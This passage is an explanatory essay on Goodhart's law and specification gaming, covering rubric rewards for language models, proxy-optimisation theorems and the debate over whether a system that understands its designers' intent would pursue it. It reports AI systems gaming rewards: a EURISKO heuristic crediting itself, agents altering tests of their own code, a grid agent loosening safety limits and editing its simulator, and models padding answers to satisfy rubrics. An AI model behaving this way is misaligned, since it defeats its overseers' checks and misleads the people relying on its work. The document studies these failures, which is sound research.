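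Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, could also make it recognize things more accurately than a human does, and that it "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley-faces. He added that he had moved beyond his 2001 proposal and that critics should address his newer ones. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a program learns to get more reward, with one type of neural network.

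In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) said he had singled out Hibbard for publishing an idea, although many other researchers had made similar mistakes. He maintained that the problem applied to learning from examples and rewards in general. Hibbard replied in the same discussion that Yudkowsky had shown only specific examples that "fail trivially", not a general problem.

If detectors are perfect, Hibbard is right about the smiley-faces. A picture is not a human face, so a machine that accepted one would have a grounding failure, which better recognition would fix. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) had already quoted two other examples from Yudkowsky, vast numbers of tiny mannequins and a euphoria drug, which covered voices and body language as well as faces. The same reply applies to the mannequins, since they aren't human either. But it doesn't apply to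 the drug, because drugged people have human faces, voices and bodies, and a perfect detector would correctly report that they were smiling.

Hibbard could say that the machine would recognise happiness itself, not just its outward signs. People would then have to decide whether drugged bliss counts as happiness, because more accurate recognition can't settle that question. In a 2005 paper, Hibbard addressed it by pointing to a form of happiness that drugs don't induce. This distinction is reasonable, but it adds a criterion to the proposal that the original signs did not include.

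When a commenter made a point similar to Hibbard's, Yudkowsky answered that telling cases apart doesn't settle how to classify them. The smile of somebody with severe facial burns also looks unlike the smiles in most photographs. A machine may notice that this smile and a molecular smiley-face are both unusual, but it still needs some basis for counting one and not the other. And if its reward depends on smiles, seeing clearly that smiles differ from happiness won't change what earns the reward. (Whether a system that knows what its designers meant would act on that knowledge is a separate dispute.)

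The number of features creates the general problem that Hibbard asked for. His reply works against any single bad example, because a designer can always exclude a case that somebody has described, but it doesn't deal with unwanted profiles that nobody has thought of.

### Adding clauses to the list

Hibbard's later proposals met the same kind of objection. In 2004 he suggested that a machine could learn what happiness is partly from people's expressions of agreement. A critic replied that the machine might count tiny molecular loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. In another version, the machine would model what would make each person happy in the long term, and a critic imagined it finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on.

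These objections resemble an optimiser's search for cases that satisfy a definition. When a new clause rules out some cases, the optimiser moves to the easiest remaining case to produce. This is often close to the previous one, since most of what made that one easy still applies. For example, after a clause about nails was added to Plato's definition, Diogenes could have glued false nails to the same chicken.

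Patching can still work if the ten-feature example is changed so that the real thing, which has all ten features, costs 7.5. Faking the features separately still costs 1 each, or 10 in total.

| Features listed | Profiles that pass | Cost of the cheapest fake | What the optimiser produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 4 | A fake with 4 features |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | A fake with 5 features |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | A fake with 7 features |
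| 8 | 4 | 8 | The real thing, for 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 | None possible | The real thing, for 7.5 |

Going from four clauses to seven removes 56 of the 64 passing profiles, but the optimiser still produces a fake. With an eighth clause, a fake takes more effort to produce than the real thing, so the designer doesn't need to list the last two features. Similarly, a forger might copy any one security feature of a banknote, but copying all of them well enough is seldom worth the trouble.

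If a more capable optimiser can fake each feature with 0.5 units of effort, faking nine takes only 4.5, and only requiring the full list is enough. Yudkowsky made this point about the mannequins in 2003. He expected the scheme to "appear to work" until the machine could physically replace people.

Patching also requires someone to notice each failure and still be able to change the list. Plato could revise his definition because counting a plucked chicken as a human did no harm. A designer may not get a second attempt if the system takes actions that can't be undone.

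### Two programs that met their criteria

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote before he started Cyc, is an early example from a real program. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to look for new ideas, and gave each one a numerical worth that depended partly on its record of discoveries. Lenat reported that one heuristic the program had created soon had nearly the highest possible worth. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries. The program read the names correctly, but a name on the list no longer meant that the heuristic had contributed anything. In response, Lenat put part of the code where heuristics couldn't change it.

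The evidence for this story is Lenat's own account of one heuristic, and nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction. The story is plausible because EURISKO could edit its own records, but it does not show how often such things happened.

A robot experiment provides more detail. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack didn't work from ordinary starting positions, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore wrote geometric conditions for partial progress:

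| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick. | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table. | 0.25 |
| Stacking | The first brick is on top of the second. | 1 |

The fullest version also gave rewards that increased smoothly as the arm approached the brick and then the stacking position. Since this was a simulation, the program had the exact position of every object.

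The grasping condition tests whether the brick is above a certain height, not whether the arm is holding it. The researchers reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While designing the rewards, however, they calculated this one from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to get it by flipping the brick. In other runs, the arm picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.

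Another failure looks similar but has a different cause. Sometimes the arm held the brick and never stacked it, even though the list correctly ranked stacking higher, with four times the reward for holding. The arm learned by small changes, and the first changes towards stacking lowered its reward because it lost the grasping reward before gaining the stacking one.

Popov and colleagues repaired these failures, and a trained arm eventually succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They could also drop most of the list when they started the arm partway through successful attempts by an already trained program, because the reward for a finished stack was then enough by itself. A finished stack is nearly the whole target, whereas designers of medical advice or essay-writing systems have no condition that exact to reward.

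### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. For questions without such a check, many use a rubric or checklist, which lists what a good answer should contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic test. The usual method goes as follows:

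1. A strong language model, or sometimes a human expert, writes criteria for each training question and gives each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.
5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

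Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate the patient should receive in the first four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric has seven items. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, they are:

- **Essential, 1.0 each:** applying the right formula, and recommending the right dose.
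- **Important, 0.7 each:** explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first, showing the calculation, and using the patient's data accurately.
- **Optional, 0.3:** interpreting one of the blood measurements.
- **Pitfall, 0.9:** not failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast.

The seven weights add up to 5.3, and none is larger than the dose's 1.0. A reply that gave only the right dose would answer the question and score 1.0/5.3, or 0.19. A long reply that recommended the wrong dose but met the other six criteria would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

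### Gains over other rewards

Rubrics have nevertheless improved models in several experiments. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. They compared rubric rewards with rewards from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over the judge of up to 31% on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The second gain is smaller but more convincing, because a multiple-choice test has no rubric for the model to exploit.

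In the best method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score rather than a sum of the items. This restores some of a court's discretion, since the judge can mark an answer down heavily for missing the one thing that mattered.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested whether checklists help a model follow instructions. For each of 130,000 real user requests, a language model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored pairs of answers on every item, and short programs helped where an exact check was possible. A version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained to prefer the answer with the better weighted score. The paper compared this method with alternatives that included Skywork, a reward model, or network that predicts which answer people would prefer.

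| Training signal | InFoBench: requirements met | FollowBench: every constraint met | AlpacaEval: comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1% | 71.4% | 33.5% |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0% | 69.5% | 44.8% |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1% | 70.3% | 28.8% |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

Checklists were the only signal that improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study. They did best on benchmarks such as InFoBench and FollowBench, where users state their requirements in the request, so a list made from it is already close to what the user wants. On AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests, the reward model produced far larger gains than checklists did.

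In the project's early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. To fix this, the researchers added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring a direct response in a suitable style without unnecessary information. The published results come from models trained with this item.

### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from faults in the rubric. With a weak judge, many of the points a medical model learned to earn were undeserved. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong judge agreed with the majority of the three models on about 92% of criteria, so training with it comes reasonably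 close to the assumption of perfect detection.

The three models then compared answers from before and after this run, once with the rubric and once without it. In 432 cases neither comparison ended in a tie. In 304 of these, the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. They also rated several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
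|---|---|---|
| Criteria for what an answer should contain, share met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Criteria for what it should avoid, share met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is hard to prevent. A writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic. Open texture therefore causes more trouble for prohibitions than for requirements. Gunjal and colleagues had earlier had a similar difficulty with pitfall items. Removing all of them from the rubrics left the trained model's score at 37.2%, perhaps because the language model that wrote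 the items hadn't anticipated the mistakes that mattered.

Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Most people would want medical advice judged this way, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each condition, and they describe their evidence on the cause as correlational.

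*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the cause more directly. It describes training Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and scoring it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set had detailed criteria for each conversation, like those used in training. The second had criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that someone needs emergency care. Across three training runs, the average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the first set but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the second. Asked about a baby with a fever, one trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in the text.

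The researchers' explanation is that a weighted sum gives the same reward for criteria of very different difficulty. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about how urgent a case is, although a small model can produce the reminder with almost no effort. Before training, the researchers checked these incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. These last two changes are too small to matter, since a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

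They then kept the wording of every criterion but changed how the criteria combined, so that those in the same group earned credit only if the answer met all of them. To see why this helps, suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and a model makes the right decision about urgency 20% of the time and, independently, includes the reminder 50% of the time.

| Improvement | Gain from a weighted sum | Gain when both must hold |
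|---|---|---|
| The reminder goes from 50% to 100%. | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| With the reminder at 100%, the right decision goes from 20% to 70%. | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The easy and hard improvements raise the sum equally, but when both criteria must hold, the hard one counts five times as much.

Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss from the untrained model's 54.1. Giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score raised it to 36.7, while a run with answers 42% shorter reached only 27.1. The study's own method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, reached 36.8. All of these scores remained far below the untrained model's, so the way the criteria combine explains only part of the loss. Under grouping, a model can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

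Language models did the scoring in this study too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in a judge can't make one score fall while another rises during training. A dislike of long answers could have this effect, because the answers grew to about four times their original length. The run with shorter answers counts against this explanation, and in medicine two judges from different companies preferred the untrained model when they saw no rubric. But in science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%, so a verdict from a single model judge deserves some caution.

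The damage also varied by subject. Scores on criteria not used in training fell by 28.9 points in medicine (on a smaller set of questions), 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing, but suggests that the model may work new material into a piece instead of appending it. If so, the features of good writing occur together to some extent, and the easiest way for a model to satisfy the list is to write better.

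## Why optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose

Training on rubrics made one small model's medical answers worse but its writing better. Optimising a list of features can therefore help or harm, and several researchers have tried to work out mathematically when each outcome is likely.

Explanations of why optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose usually start from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose spending has long risen and fallen with the amount of money in people's bank accounts. If a central bank tries to limit spending by limiting those accounts, people and banks may move money into forms it doesn't count, and the old relationship breaks down. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper, lists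 it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the law in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell noticed the problem independently before Goodhart. The popular version is broader than Goodhart's and vaguer, because "ceases to be a good measure" could mean that the measure becomes slightly less informative or completely misleading.

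### Four ways to lose the target

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that Garrabrant first set out in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. All four can affect the HAPPY program. Suppose it scores people by how much they smile and laugh, and that happier people usually score higher.

If the program simply picks out the people with the highest scores, some of them will be very happy and others will just laugh easily. The group will be less happy than its scores suggest. This is regressional Goodhart, and its simplest model is

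M = G + noise,

where M is the measure and G is the goal. If happiness and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, somebody who scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in happiness. Every imperfect measure has this fault. It is also the mildest of the four, because the highest scorer is still the best choice on average, and anyone who knows how large the noise is can correct for it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* would prefer not to count it at all, since "Goodhart" suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong.

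Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from unusual conditions. Height helps basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, some of the people who laugh most may have a rare form of epilepsy that causes uncontrollable laughter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond the data and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

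Garrabrant gives a mathematical example in which searching longer first improves the results and then worsens them. Suppose M and G usually rise together, but every possible state satisfies M² + G² ≤ 25. A short search might find a state where both are about 3. A longer one finds M = 4, where G can be at most 3, and then M = 4.8, where G can be at most 1.4. At the maximum, M = 5, G must be zero. States with M this high are so rare that M and G are still strongly correlated across all states.

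Causal Goodhart happens only when the program changes the score instead of just selecting on it. Choosing a holiday camp where children already laugh a lot is sensible, but paying children at another camp to laugh does not make that camp happier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers are longer, but a model that learns this can earn more reward by adding length without adding information.

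In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else exploits the measure. If the HAPPY program gives bonuses to cheerful workplaces, managers can order their staff to smile. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said that it was not expected in the paper's experiments because the models weren't capable enough. In 2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) cited reports of agents that modified tests of their own code to improve their scores.

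The four mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A more accurate measure reduces the regressional effect. Choosing an option with a high score instead of the highest one helps with the extremal effect, and checking what causes what helps with the causal one. Keeping the measure secret can defeat some adversaries, but Garrabrant doubts it would work against one much more intelligent than people.

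### Features left off the list

A proxy that omits some of what a person cares about can fail even if every measurement is exact and nobody cheats. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such a proxy must fail. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

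If the robot settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute in that state must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an unlisted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a listed one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two in the proxy, because those are easier to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, the true value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started.

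The harm from optimising a proxy depends on how much people need the attributes it omits. Suppose four attributes start at 1 each, their total can't exceed 4, and the proxy includes only two of them. In one version, the true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of all four amounts, and the proxy is the same sum for its two attributes. A second version uses square roots instead of logarithms.

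| Each unlisted attribute | Each listed attribute | Proxy (logarithms) | True value (logarithms) | Proxy (square roots) | True value (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 | −0.58 | 2.45 | 3.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.28 | −3.32 | 2.76 | 3.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.38 | −7.83 | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 2 | Approaching 1.39 | Falls without limit | Approaching 2.83 | Approaching 2.83 |

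The robot behaves identically in both versions. With logarithms, the proxy can gain at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, while the true value falls without limit. This version might describe omitted attributes that people can't do without, such as breathable air. With square roots, the true value falls only from 4 to about 2.83, which might describe an omitted luxury.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level u, the possible states whose true value is at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The fixed total ensures this in both versions. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, a robot that optimises any incomplete proxy for long enough will bring the true value down to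 u or below, whatever method it uses.

The logarithmic version meets the second condition for every u, because the logarithm of an amount falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. The square-root version meets it only for values of u down to 2.83, because the amounts can't go below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every omission is disastrous. A designer also has to ask how low the missing attributes can go and how much people would suffer at that level.

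The harm may also be slow to appear. The table starts from the best possible division of resources, so any change makes things worse. If the listed attributes instead start at 0.5 each and the unlisted ones at 1.5, the same robot raises the true value in the logarithmic version from −0.58 to 0 before lowering it. A test that ended when the value reached 0 would show the proxy working perfectly.

One remedy is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult to make a robot protect a large set of attributes that nobody has written down.

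Another remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot can waste resources, because it might destroy much of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the person can react. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person can list the attributes where extra resources would currently add the most value, and small changes are then guaranteed to help. In the logarithmic version, these are the scarcest attributes.

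Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state. Suppose the four amounts are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The person lists only the smallest and the largest, and the robot must leave the other two alone. To maximise the sum of the two listed amounts' logarithms, the robot makes both amounts 1. The person then lists the 0.8 and the 1.2, and the robot makes those 1 as well. Each list had only two items, but the person had to know each time which attributes were scarce. The robot also has to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not stop them from changing the proxy.

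### When a measure's errors are harmless

Leaving attributes off a list is only one source of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied imperfect measures in general. They proved that the effect of optimisation depends on the tail of the error, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They assumed that the error was independent of the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped this assumption. In both papers, optimising means keeping only the cases where the measure M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four results:

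| Result | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum. |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum. |
| Weak | The average value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The goal falls towards its minimum. |

The benign result occurs when both the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. Suppose happiness has a variance of 4 and the error an independent variance of 1. Among people who score above a high threshold m, average happiness is about 0.8m, so raising the threshold continues to select happier people. The correlation disappears because everyone left has nearly the same score, and the small differences between their scores barely predict who is happier.

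Large errors are much more common if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that happiness exceeds x is e^(−x), while the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x². The error is then about 220 times as likely as happiness to exceed 10, and over a million times as likely to exceed 20. A very high score is therefore almost certainly due to a large error. If the errors are independent of happiness, the people with the highest scores will on average be no happier than anyone else. In this weak form, the benefit of moderate selection disappears as selection becomes extreme.

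The strong form can occur when large errors go with low values of the goal. For instance, managers might put the most pressure to smile on their unhappiest staff. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the average value of the goal above a high threshold is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

Here η is the smallest possible error, and a larger b gives the error a thinner tail. If η is 1 and the threshold is 10, the average value of the goal falls to about 0.01 when b is 3 and about 0.001 when b is 4. A thinner tail makes the outcome worse in this example, although it helped when the error was independent of the goal.

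An incomplete list of attributes resembles the strong case more than the independent one. When the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model takes resources from an unlisted attribute, the proxy rises but doesn't count the resulting loss of true value, so the error grows with the damage.

These results are hard to use in advance because the tail consists of cases more extreme than most anyone has seen. Majka and El-Mhamdi also point out that in practice people can't observe the goal or the error directly. They suggest combining several proxies and studying how common heavy tails are in real applications. Raising a threshold models selection, so it also doesn't cover a program that pays people to laugh.

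### Stopping before the target falls

A designer who must use a doubtful proxy can also limit how far the system optimises it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated thousands of small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid. They gave each problem a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the program optimised the proxy harder. This figure doesn't measure how often real proxies fail, because the researchers chose both the problems and the range of proxies.

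They explain the fall geometrically, representing a program's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a region with flat sides, and each reward increases fastest in one direction.

Suppose the HAPPY program can arrange x hours of paid laughter a day, up to 8, and y hours of good company, up to 4. The proxy is x + 2y, because both produce laughter, but the true value is 2y − x, because people dislike having to laugh for money.

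1. The program starts with neither and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds two hours of company for every hour of paid laughter. When it reaches 4 hours of company and 2 of paid laughter, the proxy is 10 and the true value is 6.
2. It can't add any more company, so it moves along this limit by adding paid laughter. At 8 hours, the proxy is 16 and the true value is 0.

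Both rewards rose together until the program hit a limit and had to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. Let θ be the largest angle by which the proxy's direction might differ from the true one. The program should stop when

gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × the proxy's fastest possible rate of gain.

In the example, the angle θ is about 53 degrees and sin θ is 0.8. The proxy's fastest rate of gain is √5, or about 2.24 per unit, so the program should stop when the rate falls below 1.79. The proxy gains at its fastest rate in the first stage and at 1 per unit in the second, so the program stops between the two stages, when the true value is 6.

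The rule is cautious because it has to work for every possible true reward within that angle. Suppose people enjoy the paid laughter, and the true value is 2.2x + 0.4y, which is also 53 degrees from the proxy. Stopping would still give a value of 6, but continuing would give 19.2. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. They recommend it when avoiding a fall is essential.

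The designer also needs a reliable estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds. To estimate the angle for a hand-written list, somebody would have to judge a range of behaviours without using the list, perhaps by asking experts to rate them.

### How much an objective has to contain

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable system. In their model, the designer's true reward depends only on the outcome. The designer gives the system a proxy for that reward. The system then learns about its environment, which determines what outcome each plan is likely to produce, and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

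Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best result a system can achieve with a plan chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value comes from a system that knows its environment but optimises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might change the world beyond recognition. They call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines.

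To stay above this threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

Here q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The designer doesn't know which environment the system will face, so p is the average chance, across the possible environments, that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome. The formula uses the outcome for which this average is highest.

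For example, if V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose we sort all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The system will bring about whichever outcome in that group the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in every group. That takes at least 4 bits per group.

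The length of a hand-written list limits how much information it can contain about what its writer wants. A list of 100 clauses, each 100 characters long and stored at 8 bits per character, has 80,000 bits, about a fiftieth of what this example requires. The designer would need about 5,000 clauses of the same length, and might need more, because the formula gives only a minimum. Cyc's 30 million assertions would exceed the minimum even at one bit each, but assertions about moose and mammals contain little information about what people want.

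Optimising a proxy can be beneficial when the system is less capable. Marklund and colleagues model limited capability with a penalty on plans that differ too much from the best uninformed ones. If some of those uninformed plans turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and capability level does better than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' law. A HAPPY program that can only choose which film to show in a hospital might be such a combination. The law doesn't provide a way to find the right level or establish how large the benefit would be.

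### Whether the bound is a forecast

The figures in this example are invented, and the result can depend heavily on them. Suppose optimising an unrelated objective usually leads to mediocre outcomes instead of nearly worthless ones, so that q is 0.4. D then falls from about 4 bits to 0.03, and the minimum from 4 million bits to about 29,000, which the list of 100 clauses could hold. Marklund and colleagues' robot example makes nearly worthless outcomes plausible for a system that can remake the world, but not for one that can only adjust a thermostat.

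The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the system no information about the value of any other. Hand-written lists don't fit this assumption well, because people write general clauses to cover many outcomes at once. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues put outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, and p becomes the chance that the system can reach some member of a group. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be attainable in the same environments. But suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The system can then reach at least one of them in about 63% of environments. If the same is true of the other groups, the minimum drops from 4 million bits to about 6.

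The theorem applies only to objectives that a designer fixes in advance. A designer who can correct the objective as the system acts doesn't have to anticipate every environment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that such corrections can work in their model, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether they work in theirs.

An objective can also reward or penalise actions directly. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, an agent manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. It reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that shut equipment down, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A rule against changing the limits or the simulator would forbid both actions whatever their results. However, nobody can specify the right actions in advance for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as curing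 cancer, and people want machines to solve those too.

Marklund and colleagues point out that many current systems don't explicitly maximise an objective once they are in use. Developers train a model, then run it without further learning. During training, they may also keep it close to an earlier version, which limits how far it can pursue a flawed reward. Some researchers worry that a trained model could still act as if it were maximising something, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it would.

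*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes the broader criticism that earlier work on Goodhart's law, including the papers by Manheim and Garrabrant, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Karwowski and colleagues, does not directly address which models would be informative about extreme outcomes. The same question arises for the 2026 bound. To use it as a forecast, somebody would have to estimate p and q for a real system and show that the system's objective and behaviour fit the assumptions. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues offer only a rough guess that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of alternative outcomes.

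## Whether a system that understands the goal will pursue it

The theorems about proxies describe a system that pursues whatever objective its designer wrote. Many people find this the least believable part of the smiling-faces stories. They argue that a machine able to rearrange the world would have to understand people very well, and anyone who understands people knows that "happy" doesn't mean a galaxy full of tiny smiles. Bill Hibbard's version of this objection was mainly about how accurately a machine could recognise things. A more ambitious version, about motives, is that a system that understood what its designers meant would do what they meant.

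Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defended the ambitious version. The title refers to a story in which a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Its programmers protest, and it carries on. Loosemore argued that no such machine could exist:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its more abstract symbols may have no clear referent, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short.
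2. When the programmers object to the drip, they give the machine strong evidence that its plan came from an error of this kind.
3. The machine in the story ignores them, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. Knowing that it is fallible while acting as if it were infallible is a contradiction. A machine that tolerated it would have ignored evidence on other occasions too, and would never have become superintelligent.
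5. So a machine can't be both superintelligent and set on the dopamine plan.

He expected a machine built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's objection in 2013. He compared the machine to a genie that knows exactly what its master wants and has no interest in providing it. His argument can also be set out in steps:

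1. A superintelligent machine would know what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they do.
2. What it does with this knowledge depends on the goal in its code.
3. The programmers wrote that goal at the start, when neither they nor the young machine understood human values well.
4. Learning that they meant something else changes what the machine does only if its goal already gives weight to what they meant.
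5. The programmers therefore have to get the early machine to care about the right thing. They can't leave this to the wiser machine it becomes, because the early machine's goal determines what the later one tries to do.

Both accept that the machine would understand the goal, but they disagree about Loosemore's second step, which treats the dopamine plan as a mistake in the machine's reasoning.

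### Whether the plan is a mistake

Suppose the HAPPY program, whose goal is to get people smiling and laughing, also has a perfect model of human psychology. It can do one of three things for a hundred people, and it correctly predicts the result of each.

| Action | People smiling and laughing | People happy |
|---|---|---|
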